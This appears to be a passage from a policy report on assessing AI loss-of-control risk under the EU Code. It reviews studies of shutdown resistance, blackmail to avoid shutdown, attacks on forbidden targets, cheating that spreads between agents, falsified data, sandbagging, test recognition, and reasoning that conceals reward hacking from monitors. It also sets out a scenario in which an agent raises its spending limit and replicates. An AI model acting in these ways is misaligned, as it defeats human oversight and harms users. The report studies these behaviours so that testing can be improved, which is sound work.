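The measure should also be applied to a language model's effects, such as money spent, files deleted or permissions obtained, rather than to the text it writes, because any model that always gives the same answer would look perfectly directed towards giving it. MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure only in a small grid world and warn that it may take too much computation in realistic settings, so it is more useful to providers as a guide to designing tests than as a ready-made test.

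Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, show how a model can pursue a goal that does not help it complete its task. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to cross a maze. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it took the key in 67.3% of runs.

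This behavior isn't dangerous, and it is fairly reasonable for a model that has learned that keys usually matter in mazes. The experiment is useful mainly for its design. Removing the door left the key with no purpose, which exposed a tendency that the original maze could not reveal. A tester could do the same with an office agent by leaving administrator passwords in a folder when the task doesn't require them.

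Arghal and colleagues argue that observing a model's behaviour is not enough to determine its goal, because a model with an unwanted goal might behave well whenever that served its purpose. They therefore also examined the model's internal activity and recovered from it a rough map of the maze, including the model's position and the exit. Detecting a hidden goal in a leading model doing office work would be much harder.

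### Whether a model stops when told to

A test of whether an agent will stop can use the three conditions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) as a clear standard. The agent should shut down when asked, should not try to prevent the request, and should otherwise do its job competently. The last condition is necessary because an agent that never did anything would meet the other two. Thorstad applies the conditions only in specified circumstances, since stopping is not always right. For instance, an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records should not stop because a stranger emails it.

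Thorstad describes what may be the most comprehensive study so far, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told the model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

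The models had a task to finish and no instruction to allow the shutdown, so those figures are less alarming than they look. The results from varying the prompt are more informative. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the current task. It fell to 2% when shutdown was given priority over "literally any other instruction".

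Google DeepMind's interpretability team then clarified the shutdown request further for three leading models. Resistance disappeared when the researchers explained how to carry out the shutdown, and also when they explained that its purpose was to replace the model with a more capable system. If the models had been trying to survive, learning that they would be replaced should have made them resist more. The results fit better with a conflict between instructions, in which the models gave too much weight to finishing the task.

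Thorstad concludes that the study gives little reason to expect resistance in a catastrophe, because it covered one harmless task and most cases of resistance came from one model. An assessment under the AI Act has to meet a lower threshold. An operator who sees an agent deleting the wrong files will type "stop" rather than carefully explain priorities, so a provider should test short and imperfect orders as well as clear ones, and report the result for each wording.

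Newer tests examine how models respond when something blocks them partway through a job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, a second AI model had just refused the agent permission to run a risky command and told it not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by repeating much the same command, and Astra never tried to.

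In the second test, where the obstacle was an ordinary warning or an "access denied" message, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training had finished, so they could not have been part of it. The situations in the second test were mostly low-stakes, and some of the persistence would probably not have bothered the user. But an agent cannot always tell which barriers matter, so it is safer to respect them.

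A model can also abandon its goal without being told to. *Technical Report* (2025) studied this "goal drift" in agents exposed to competing goals over very long runs. All of the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period or faced adversarial pressure. The study links the drift to a growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text. Testers should therefore try the stop order both early and late in a long run, because an agent that obeys it at step 5 may give it less weight after 500 steps of steady work.

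### Whether a model does things nobody asked for

The best-known example of an unrequested action comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of "agentic misalignment". In Thorstad's account, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

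The test showed that a leading model could produce blackmail without being told to, but it was much weaker evidence of a general tendency. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that the testers' own supplementary material described a scenario that closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. A fuller design would include versions with no planned shutdown, with no compromising secret, and with a legitimate way to object. If the model stopped making threats when it could appeal to a manager, the provider would know that the lack of alternatives had caused much of the behaviour.

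Results from 2026 make such comparisons easier. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a set of cyberattack exercises and planted a second, easier target outside the assigned system. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3%. OpenAI tested both models on a range of other situations too:

| Situation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
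|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by a safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for another way after a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions from other agents | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with a policy on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a serious flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

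The row on asking the user shows how much of the risk depends on the product. A written policy on when to get approval cut Sol's rate by more than half, without any change to the model. The policy had little effect on Astra, which training had already made more cautious.

Astra improved most in the narrow tests and less in simulated coding work, where serious flags fell by about half. OpenAI says it built no training exercises to imitate the planted target, although its training penalises cheating in general. It also warns that a result of zero in one unusual test does not show that the model would respect every boundary.

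Training against bad behaviour can also teach a model to hide it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers rewarded models for reasoning that passed a monitor. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but their written reasoning no longer showed the intention. A provider that reports that training has reduced covert behaviour should therefore include tests that do not depend on what the model writes about itself.

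Outside testers found problems that OpenAI's planted targets had not exposed. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Most of the problem therefore came from gaps in the instructions, as with the credit card in the flight example. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply.

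Apollo Research tested whether models would falsify data in a simulated study of AI welfare. Astra entered false labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In 20,000 further runs, the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra entered no false labels. At the original rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained them, so chance does not plausibly explain the drop. The models may have been trying to influence the study's outcome, or the longer prompt may have reminded Astra that accuracy mattered.

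In most of these cases, the model used forbidden means to reach a goal that someone had given it. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding mainly to eagerness to finish and a habit of treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. Its most severe category of misbehaviour is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither model received such a flag in 54,218 simulated tasks. This is some evidence against independent goals in everyday coding, but an agent without such goals can still harm users, for example by deleting their data to finish a job.

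### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's behaviour also depends on what it sees other agents do. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each contained one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could pass only by writing code to fit that test, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

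Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions. 94% of those that saw a cheat the automatic check had accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Luna was an extreme case, but a single accepted cheat also greatly raised the cheating rates of other models. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%.

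To find out why, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a later audit overturning the cheat's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough to prevent further cheating if other agents can still read it.

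Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, or they may copy a method because it works. When agents had no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of the 68 that did not read that sentence. This difference suggests that agents took the sentence as permission. But many agents also copied cheats labelled "rejected", which suggests that seeing a working solution was enough for them to cheat.

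The tendency to cheat persisted within a conversation. Vaid gave agents a second problem and an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect.

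Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% after three rounds. No submission in these networks had an "accepted" label. When the agents moved to a second problem, none cheated.

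Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But an earlier study by Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result does not establish a ranking of developers.

The experiments covered only programming. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they give little evidence of how often cheating would break out on its own. They do show that a provider cannot describe a model's tendency to cheat with a single number. A provider that tested Luna alone would report a cheating rate of 7%, while a customer running a team of agents with a shared record could see nearly all of them cheat. For any model that customers are likely to run in teams, the provider should include tests in which agents can read one another's work.

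### The dispute over motives

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think that much of the research on "scheming" reads human motives into scripted situations. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Excitement about the ape research faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

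They think researchers who write a story in which blackmail is the convenient way to reach a goal are prompting the model in a similar way. They suggest replacing the menacing story with a harmless one. For example, a model that is told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, may waver between the two. This has the same structure as wavering between finishing a task and shutting down, but nobody would take the dessert case as a sign of danger. They also compare models to actors, since playing a gangster doesn't show how an actor behaves off stage.

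One study counted a model as cheating at chess if it made an unexpected move, which could have been just a bad move. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the study's claim about o3, because that model tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. They say they want stricter methods because they take the risks seriously.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for incidents outside the laboratory, agrees that the experiments often barely resemble real conditions and that researchers should distinguish more clearly between capability and propensity, but it still considers the behaviour concerning. Some newer experiments also meet the demand for controls. Vaid registered the designs in advance and changed one label at a time, while the tests by Apollo and the UK institute compared different instructions for the same task.

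Better controls do not answer the point about actors, but playing a role explains the behaviour without making it safe. A threat on stage harms nobody because everything around the actor is a prop, whereas an agent that treats its situation as fiction may have a real email account. The UK institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their task.

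It may be impossible at present to settle whether models really have goals, but a tester can still compare how well different descriptions predict behaviour in a new situation. In the shutdown experiments, "it is trying to survive" predicted that the model would resist more when it learned of its replacement. "It is trying to finish the task" predicted that it would resist less as the order became clearer, and this description matched the model's behaviour better. The difference matters in practice because clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding but are unlikely to remove a stable aim.

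In the assessment, a provider can describe what the model did without attributing motives to it. Both sides of the dispute could accept a finding such as "The model continued after an order to stop in 2 of 100 runs", and it is enough to start estimating the risk.

### From a test rate to a rate in use

A rate from a test applies only to the situations that the tester chose. To estimate how often the behaviour would occur in use, a provider also needs to know how often those situations arise:

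rate in use = frequency of the situation × rate of misbehaviour in that situation

Suppose a model ignores an order to stop in 20% of test runs in which stopping would leave its task unfinished, and that such a conflict arises in one of every 10,000 real sessions. The model would then ignore an order to stop in one of every 50,000 real sessions. If customers ran ten million sessions a day, this would happen 200 times a day. A high test rate can therefore exaggerate the danger to any one user, but even a tiny rate in use can matter when a model has very many users.

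Many testers look for situations where a model behaves worst. Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs but received serious flags in 0.135% of simulated coding tasks. The two figures measure different behaviour and are not directly comparable, but the gap between them shows that quoting the first as Sol's rate of misconduct would be misleading. OpenAI repeatedly warns against reading its test results this way.

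Tests can also understate the risk. Most are shorter than real jobs and involve a single agent, so they can miss goal drift and the spread of cheating among agents. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which may change how they behave. The formula also fails if customers use the model in situations the tester never considered.

OpenAI simulated coding tasks to better estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had each model produce a new ending while another AI model imitated the software tools' responses. A judge asked to pick the real version from a pair chose the imitation 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

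But the simulation replaces only the last turn, so it cannot show problems that a new model would have caused earlier in the conversation. OpenAI's engineers also give agents different work than most customers do, and OpenAI considers the results more useful for judging its internal risk than for measuring safety outside the company. A provider with different customers would need to draw its sample from those customers' work, as far as privacy rules allow.

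A low average level of misaligned behaviour may not be enough to judge a model's risk. Anthropic's automated assessment of Claude Mythos 5 found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. With the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

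## Checking whether the test results can be trusted

A test can understate a model's capabilities because of weak tools, refusals or deliberate failure, or overstate them because of leaked answers or lenient marking. In a risk assessment, understating them is usually worse, because it can lead a provider to release a model without the safeguards it needs. The Code addresses both errors in Appendix 3, which sets standards for testing.

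### What Appendix 3 asks for

The appendix applies to the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before putting a model on the market. Samwald and colleagues allow lighter tests, such as automated ones, between full assessments, and these don't have to meet the same standards.

Three of the requirements are internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its score reflects the ability or tendency the tester wants to measure, and not a broken tool or a marking error. It has external validity if the result carries over to conditions outside the test. It is reproducible if another team that follows the same procedure gets a similar result.

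| Requirement | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|
| Internal validity | Failed runs, for software faults, refusals and marking errors |
| External validity | How the test's tools, users and time limits differ from those in real use |
| Reproducibility | Records of the prompts, model version, settings and number of runs |
| State-of-the-art elicitation | Scores with several scaffolds and computing budgets |
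| Match with expected use | Whether the scaffold and tools are at least as good as those customers will have |
| Tests of safeguards | Results after attempts to bypass the safeguards or train them away |
| Qualified team, access and resources | The team's experience, and which model versions and internal data it could examine |
| Adequate time | The dates on which access began and ended |
| Independent external evaluation | Who did the work and on what terms, or which exception the provider used |

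The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate period for most risks and methods, though this is a guide rather than a fixed minimum. The period covers designing or adapting a test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. METR usually needs one or two weeks just to run its established time-horizon test, so four weeks is not generous for a team that has to build a new one.

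Evaluators need enough access to the model as well as enough time. A model trained to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks may fail a cyberattack test even if it has the skill. Evaluators should therefore have access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may also need the model's written reasoning and a record of its internal activity.

A signatory's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples are enough to reveal a fault that affects most runs, but they can easily miss a less common one. If a broken tool spoiled 10% of runs, an assessor would have only a 41% chance of seeing a spoiled run among five samples, and would need 29 samples for a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and often should when a test consists of long agent runs.

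### When the set-up hides an ability

A scaffold that loses track of files or cuts off long outputs will make a model look less autonomous than it is. The format of a test can also have a large effect. In planning puzzles used by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the best result fell by almost half when models had to act one step at a time.

Those were older models solving puzzles, so the gap may be larger or smaller for current agents. A provider can measure its own gap by running the same tasks with a basic scaffold and with the best one it can build. A modest gain in success rate can mean a much longer time horizon. The invented model from the explanation of time horizons completes four-hour tasks 50% of the time and has a slope of 0.6. If a better scaffold raised that success rate to 65% and left the slope unchanged, the model's 50% horizon would double to about eight hours.

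The Code sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant risk scenario, and they must test with tools and scaffolding that match what the provider expects customers to use. For example, a company might run the model in a restricted office assistant, while a criminal group might spend weeks building a scaffold for attacks. A provider that tested the model only in the office assistant would meet the second standard but not the first.

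One sign of poor elicitation is that the score is still rising when the tester stops. If the success rate rises from 40% to 48% to 55% as the tester doubles the computing budget twice, 55% is a lower limit on the model's ability. Other signs are runs that end because the budget ran out, and large differences in score between scaffolds that should be equivalent.

Developers do not always know how close their tests have come to measuring a model's full ability. In a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the capabilities it tested. The Code requires signatories to allow for this uncertainty when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

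### Contaminated and saturated tests

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. The model can then do well by remembering. Testers can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same difficulty, or by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer planning puzzles when researchers scrambled the names. Scrambling could cause such a drop even without contamination, because meaningful names help a model work out what each action does.

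An agent with internet access may also find a published solution during the test. The tester can search the run logs for this, but contamination from training doesn't show up in them.

A test is saturated if the best models solve nearly all of its tasks. Suppose one model succeeds on 98% of tasks and another on 99%. The second fails half as often, but a test with 100 tasks could not reliably distinguish them. A test that is far too hard has the same problem, because every model scores close to zero.

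Saturation already limits what outside testers can conclude. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly estimate an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR could not establish one, although the model sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. A provider in this position should report that the test found no upper limit, rather than treat the test's highest difficulty as the limit of the model's ability.

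### How little the well-known benchmarks cover

A test can be uncontaminated and unsaturated and still measure the wrong thing. Bench-2-CoP, a study by Prandi and colleagues, used five benchmarks that leading developers cited in public documents, including the exam-style MMLU, plus Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts. A language model sorted the questions by the entries in the Code and could give one question several labels.

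| Entry in the Code | Questions out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Tendency to "hallucinate" | 104,640 |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 |
| Goal-pursuing, harmful resistance or power-seeking | 15 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |

The researchers also grouped the labels by systemic risk. They counted 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, as relevant to loss of control. Even this small share overstates the coverage, because 813 of those questions concerned misalignment with human intent, and most of the 813 tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. Correct answers to such questions don't show that a model would obey an order to stop.

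Before labelling the full set, Prandi and colleagues compared three language models with human experts on 597 questions. The chosen model's labels agreed well with the experts' overall. But autonomy questions were so rare that the sample almost certainly contained none, so the comparison cannot show how well the model recognised them. The exact count of five autonomy questions is therefore unreliable. The general finding that such questions are rare is much more reliable, because a multiple-choice exam gives a model no opportunity to act without help.

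Coverage has improved since then, mainly through specialised tests. METR has added longer tasks, the UK AI Security Institute tests the stages of self-replication, and OpenAI has measured whether its models respect a refusal or attack a forbidden target. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, says safety benchmarks are still being developed and new initiatives are emerging for the risks named in the Code. To find out how much of the gap remains, someone would have to repeat the Bench-2-CoP exercise on the tests developers now use.

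Assessors should start from the risk scenario and identify which tests are relevant to each step, because even a long table of benchmark results may not show whether the model can copy itself or will accept correction.

### Models that recognise a test

A test of behaviour is less informative if the model detects that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model treated its situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice. It gives lower figures for three earlier models: 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

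To get these figures, an investigator reviewed each transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. Anthropic counted scores of 6 or more, which mean that the internal evidence connects the model's recognition of a test to something concrete it did. This method can detect recognition that the model never mentions in writing. The rates apply to Anthropic's audit scenarios, some of which may look more like tests than ordinary work does.

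cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. The model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or it might take more risks because it thinks nothing is real. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, a reader cannot correct for it.

Suppose a model ignores a stop order in 5% of runs when it believes the situation is real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43% of runs, the tester will observe a rate of about 3.3%. If it suspects a test in 90% of runs, the observed rate will fall to 1.4%, even though the model would behave the same way in real use. If the model behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, even a 90% recognition rate would not distort the result.

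A useful first check is to compare the runs in which the model recognised the test with the other runs, but this can mislead because the most contrived scenarios may also be the most tempting. Running the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test is a better check. Researchers can also try to suppress the internal activity linked to recognition and see whether the behaviour changes. These checks can still miss cases, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that recognition may be more common than the company believes.

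Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is a related problem in capability tests. A model that expects a high score to lead to restrictions could fail on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers sandbagging together with test recognition in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It is hard to measure how often sandbagging happens because a deliberate failure can look exactly like a lack of skill, so there is no straightforward equivalent of Anthropic's 43% for sandbagging.

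Evaluators can look for patterns that a lack of ability would not explain. For example, a model might fail easy questions in a sensitive subject but answer harder ones correctly in neighbouring subjects, or its score might jump after a little extra training. If 20 worked examples raise a model's score from 30% to 80%, it probably had most of the ability already, since so few examples could hardly teach it the subject. If the score stays low, that is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it might resist the training or the examples might be poor.

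### Why written reasoning is weaker evidence than it was

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they act. This text has been one of the best ways to catch test recognition, deliberate underperformance and cheating, because it often included explicit statements of what the model was going to do. Training can make the text less reliable as evidence by giving models an incentive to leave things out.

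In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google analysed a small training run in which the training process had access to the model's reasoning and so put pressure on what the model wrote there (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a weakness in the marking instead of doing the task properly. The share of these shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

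Over the same run, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with it became 26% more common in the model's solutions. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for those terms would have concluded that the model was cheating far less, when it was probably cheating more.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the training process had no access to the reasoning. In that second run, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, probably caused the change. This run did not contribute to any production model, so 36.4% is not an estimate for Gemini 4 Argon or any other product.

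Models can also differ in how well they control what their reasoning shows. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at this, but that nobody knew when it came out because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist. The problem extends beyond one company. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

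Written reasoning is still useful evidence. If a model writes that it will fake a result and then does so, that is strong evidence of cheating, but the absence of suspicious reasoning is much weaker evidence that it did not cheat. A provider should therefore count shortcuts by examining the finished work and the record of actions, and use the reasoning to help explain them. It should also tell evaluators whether any stage of training rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning, because they need to know this to interpret reasoning that contains nothing suspicious.

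### Independent external evaluators

A provider benefits from a reassuring result, and its staff may share assumptions that an outsider would question. Appendix 3 therefore requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model too. They need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, since it could otherwise learn to pass the test.

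The first of two exceptions covers a model that is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the provider must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. This exception is only as reliable as the benchmarks. If both models score close to 100%, their equal results do not show that they are equally capable.

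The second exception applies if the provider searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not find one. The provider must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

METR (2026), an outside evaluator, had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 with visible reasoning for its September assessment. That is half the period in the Code's guide. METR called the assessment preliminary and relied mainly on other evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic staff member. The short testing period therefore does not show that Anthropic fell short of the Code, but it does mean that much of the evidence came from the company under assessment.

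METR worked without payment and wrote the first draft of its summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. The same terms applied to Claude Mythos 5.2. For that model, METR (2026) refers readers to a later assessment, based on much more internal information, for its broader view of research automation. Working without payment removes one financial reason to please the developer, but it also limits how much work an evaluator can afford to do. The effect of the developer's right to edit is harder to judge, because readers see only the final text.

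The Code gives stronger protection to external evaluators who study a model after release. Signatories must give them free access, must not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them.

The AI Office is working on a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October. Evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts broadly welcomed the proposal but raised questions and concerns, and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office says its current views may change.

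This work concerns evaluators whom providers engage. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop, the work does not cover experts whom the Commission appoints to conduct its own evaluations.

Another approach is embedded evaluation, which gives independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period, as the European Commission's *Call for participants* of November explains. The evaluators could read records of incidents that never became public, for instance, or check whether training had penalised a model's written reasoning. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI towards such evaluations, in a notice published alongside its *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026).

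Closer access can make evaluators less independent. Someone who works beside a company's engineers for a year may come to see things as they do, or hope for a job there. The AI Office plans to discuss rotation and cooling-off periods at a workshop in January 2027. It has also asked what evaluators should be able to publish and on what grounds a provider could redact their reports. An evaluator who has excellent access but can't publish may improve the provider's decisions, but other people will have little reason to trust those decisions.

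### How much testing is worth its cost

Every item in Appendix 3 costs money, and some take time that a provider would rather spend on release. EU law limits how much more a regulator can demand. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for its aim, necessary and balanced. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues apply these conditions to model testing in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026). Several of them work at the AI Office, but they write in a personal capacity, and Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026) states that the paper does not represent the office's views.

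A suitable test provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest judging this by whether the test is realistic, can detect meaningful changes in performance, relates to a specific risk and follows sound measurement practice. A saturated benchmark is poor at detecting changes in performance, even if it is cheap to run. A test is necessary if no less burdensome test is at least as effective. It fails the balancing condition if its burden clearly outweighs the value of the information it provides.

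Three tests measure a model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap. It points the model to the relevant code, so failure is useful evidence that the model lacks this ability, but success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to expert work and distinguishes between levels of skill, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first, and the others only if the result was inconclusive or worrying.

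The argument against heavier testing is strongest when the result would not change any decision. If a provider already assumes in its risk scenarios that its model can replicate itself, and has put the corresponding safeguards in place, an expensive end-to-end replication test could justify relaxing those safeguards but would not make anyone safer in the meantime. The same test could also take up most of a small provider's budget but very little of a large company's. Mougan and colleagues would consider the provider's size and how far it created its own constraints. A tight release date that the company chose itself would presumably be a weak reason for lighter testing.

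Realistic tests can also endanger outsiders. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation. It had given them internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then tightened internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered its test design before resuming most of its work. A sealed environment is safer, but a model may more easily recognise it as a test.

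These costs justify choosing tests carefully, but they give the developers of the most capable models little reason to stop early. Starting with cheap tests mainly saves money for providers whose models are well behind the best, because a model that clearly fails a cheap test does not need an expensive one. The leading models now pass most cheap tests of autonomy, so their developers will usually have to go on to the expensive ones. METR's 38 difficult tasks were not enough to find an upper limit for Mythos 5. Mougan and colleagues also give considerable weight to the precautionary principle, which favours continuing until the evaluators have adequate confidence in their estimate of the risk.

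## How a provider decides whether the risk is acceptable

Once a provider has test results and knows how far to trust them, it has to decide whether it can release the model. The Code requires it to set the rules for this decision in advance, in a document called a Safety and Security Framework. A provider that wrote its rules after seeing the results could choose ones that its model passed. The Code also requires signatories to approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and to give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

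### From a scenario to an estimate

After listing the risks, a signatory writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm. A company about to release a coding agent might write a loss-of-control scenario in which the agent reaches a spending limit during an overnight job, finds an administrator's password, raises the limit and starts extra copies of itself. When the operator orders it to stop, the copies restart one another. The steps depend on different features of the model and its setting, so they need different evidence.

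| Step | What makes it possible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs all night without review | The customer's permissions | Product settings and usage records |
| It finds a way past the spending limit | Planning | Long tasks with a disruption partway through |
| It uses a password nobody gave it | Goal pursuit | Tests with planted passwords |
| It keeps its copies running | Capability to act autonomously | Replication tests |
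| The copies undo the stop order | Resistance to correction | Shutdown tests with several agents |

The harm happens only if every step in the scenario happens, so the provider can look for the step that is easiest to block. Storing passwords where the agent can't read them would stop this scenario early, but the provider can only advise its customers to do this.

The signatory then estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. It combines its test results with information that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident records, forecasts and expert interviews. Under the Code, the signatory can express the estimate in words, as a matrix or as a range of numbers. Numbers are easier to check later. If a signatory puts the chance of a scenario at 1% to 3% a year and it happens twice in six months, the estimate was almost certainly wrong, whereas an estimate of "moderate" is compatible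 with almost any outcome.

### Risk tiers and safety margins

A systemic risk tier is a predefined level of risk that triggers particular safeguards when a model reaches it. Signatories must use tiers for the four compulsory risks. Each tier must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. A measurable tier might be "completes half of the tasks that take an expert 40 hours" rather than "able to plan strategically".

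Signatories may add propensities to a tier's definition, but every tier needs a capability, so a provider cannot define a tier by goal pursuit alone. Adding a propensity can weaken the tier. If a tier required both a 40-hour horizon and ignoring 1% of stop orders, a model with that horizon would stay below the tier even if it obeyed only because it recognised the test. It is safer to let the capability alone trigger the tier and to use evidence about propensities to decide how strict the safeguards should be.

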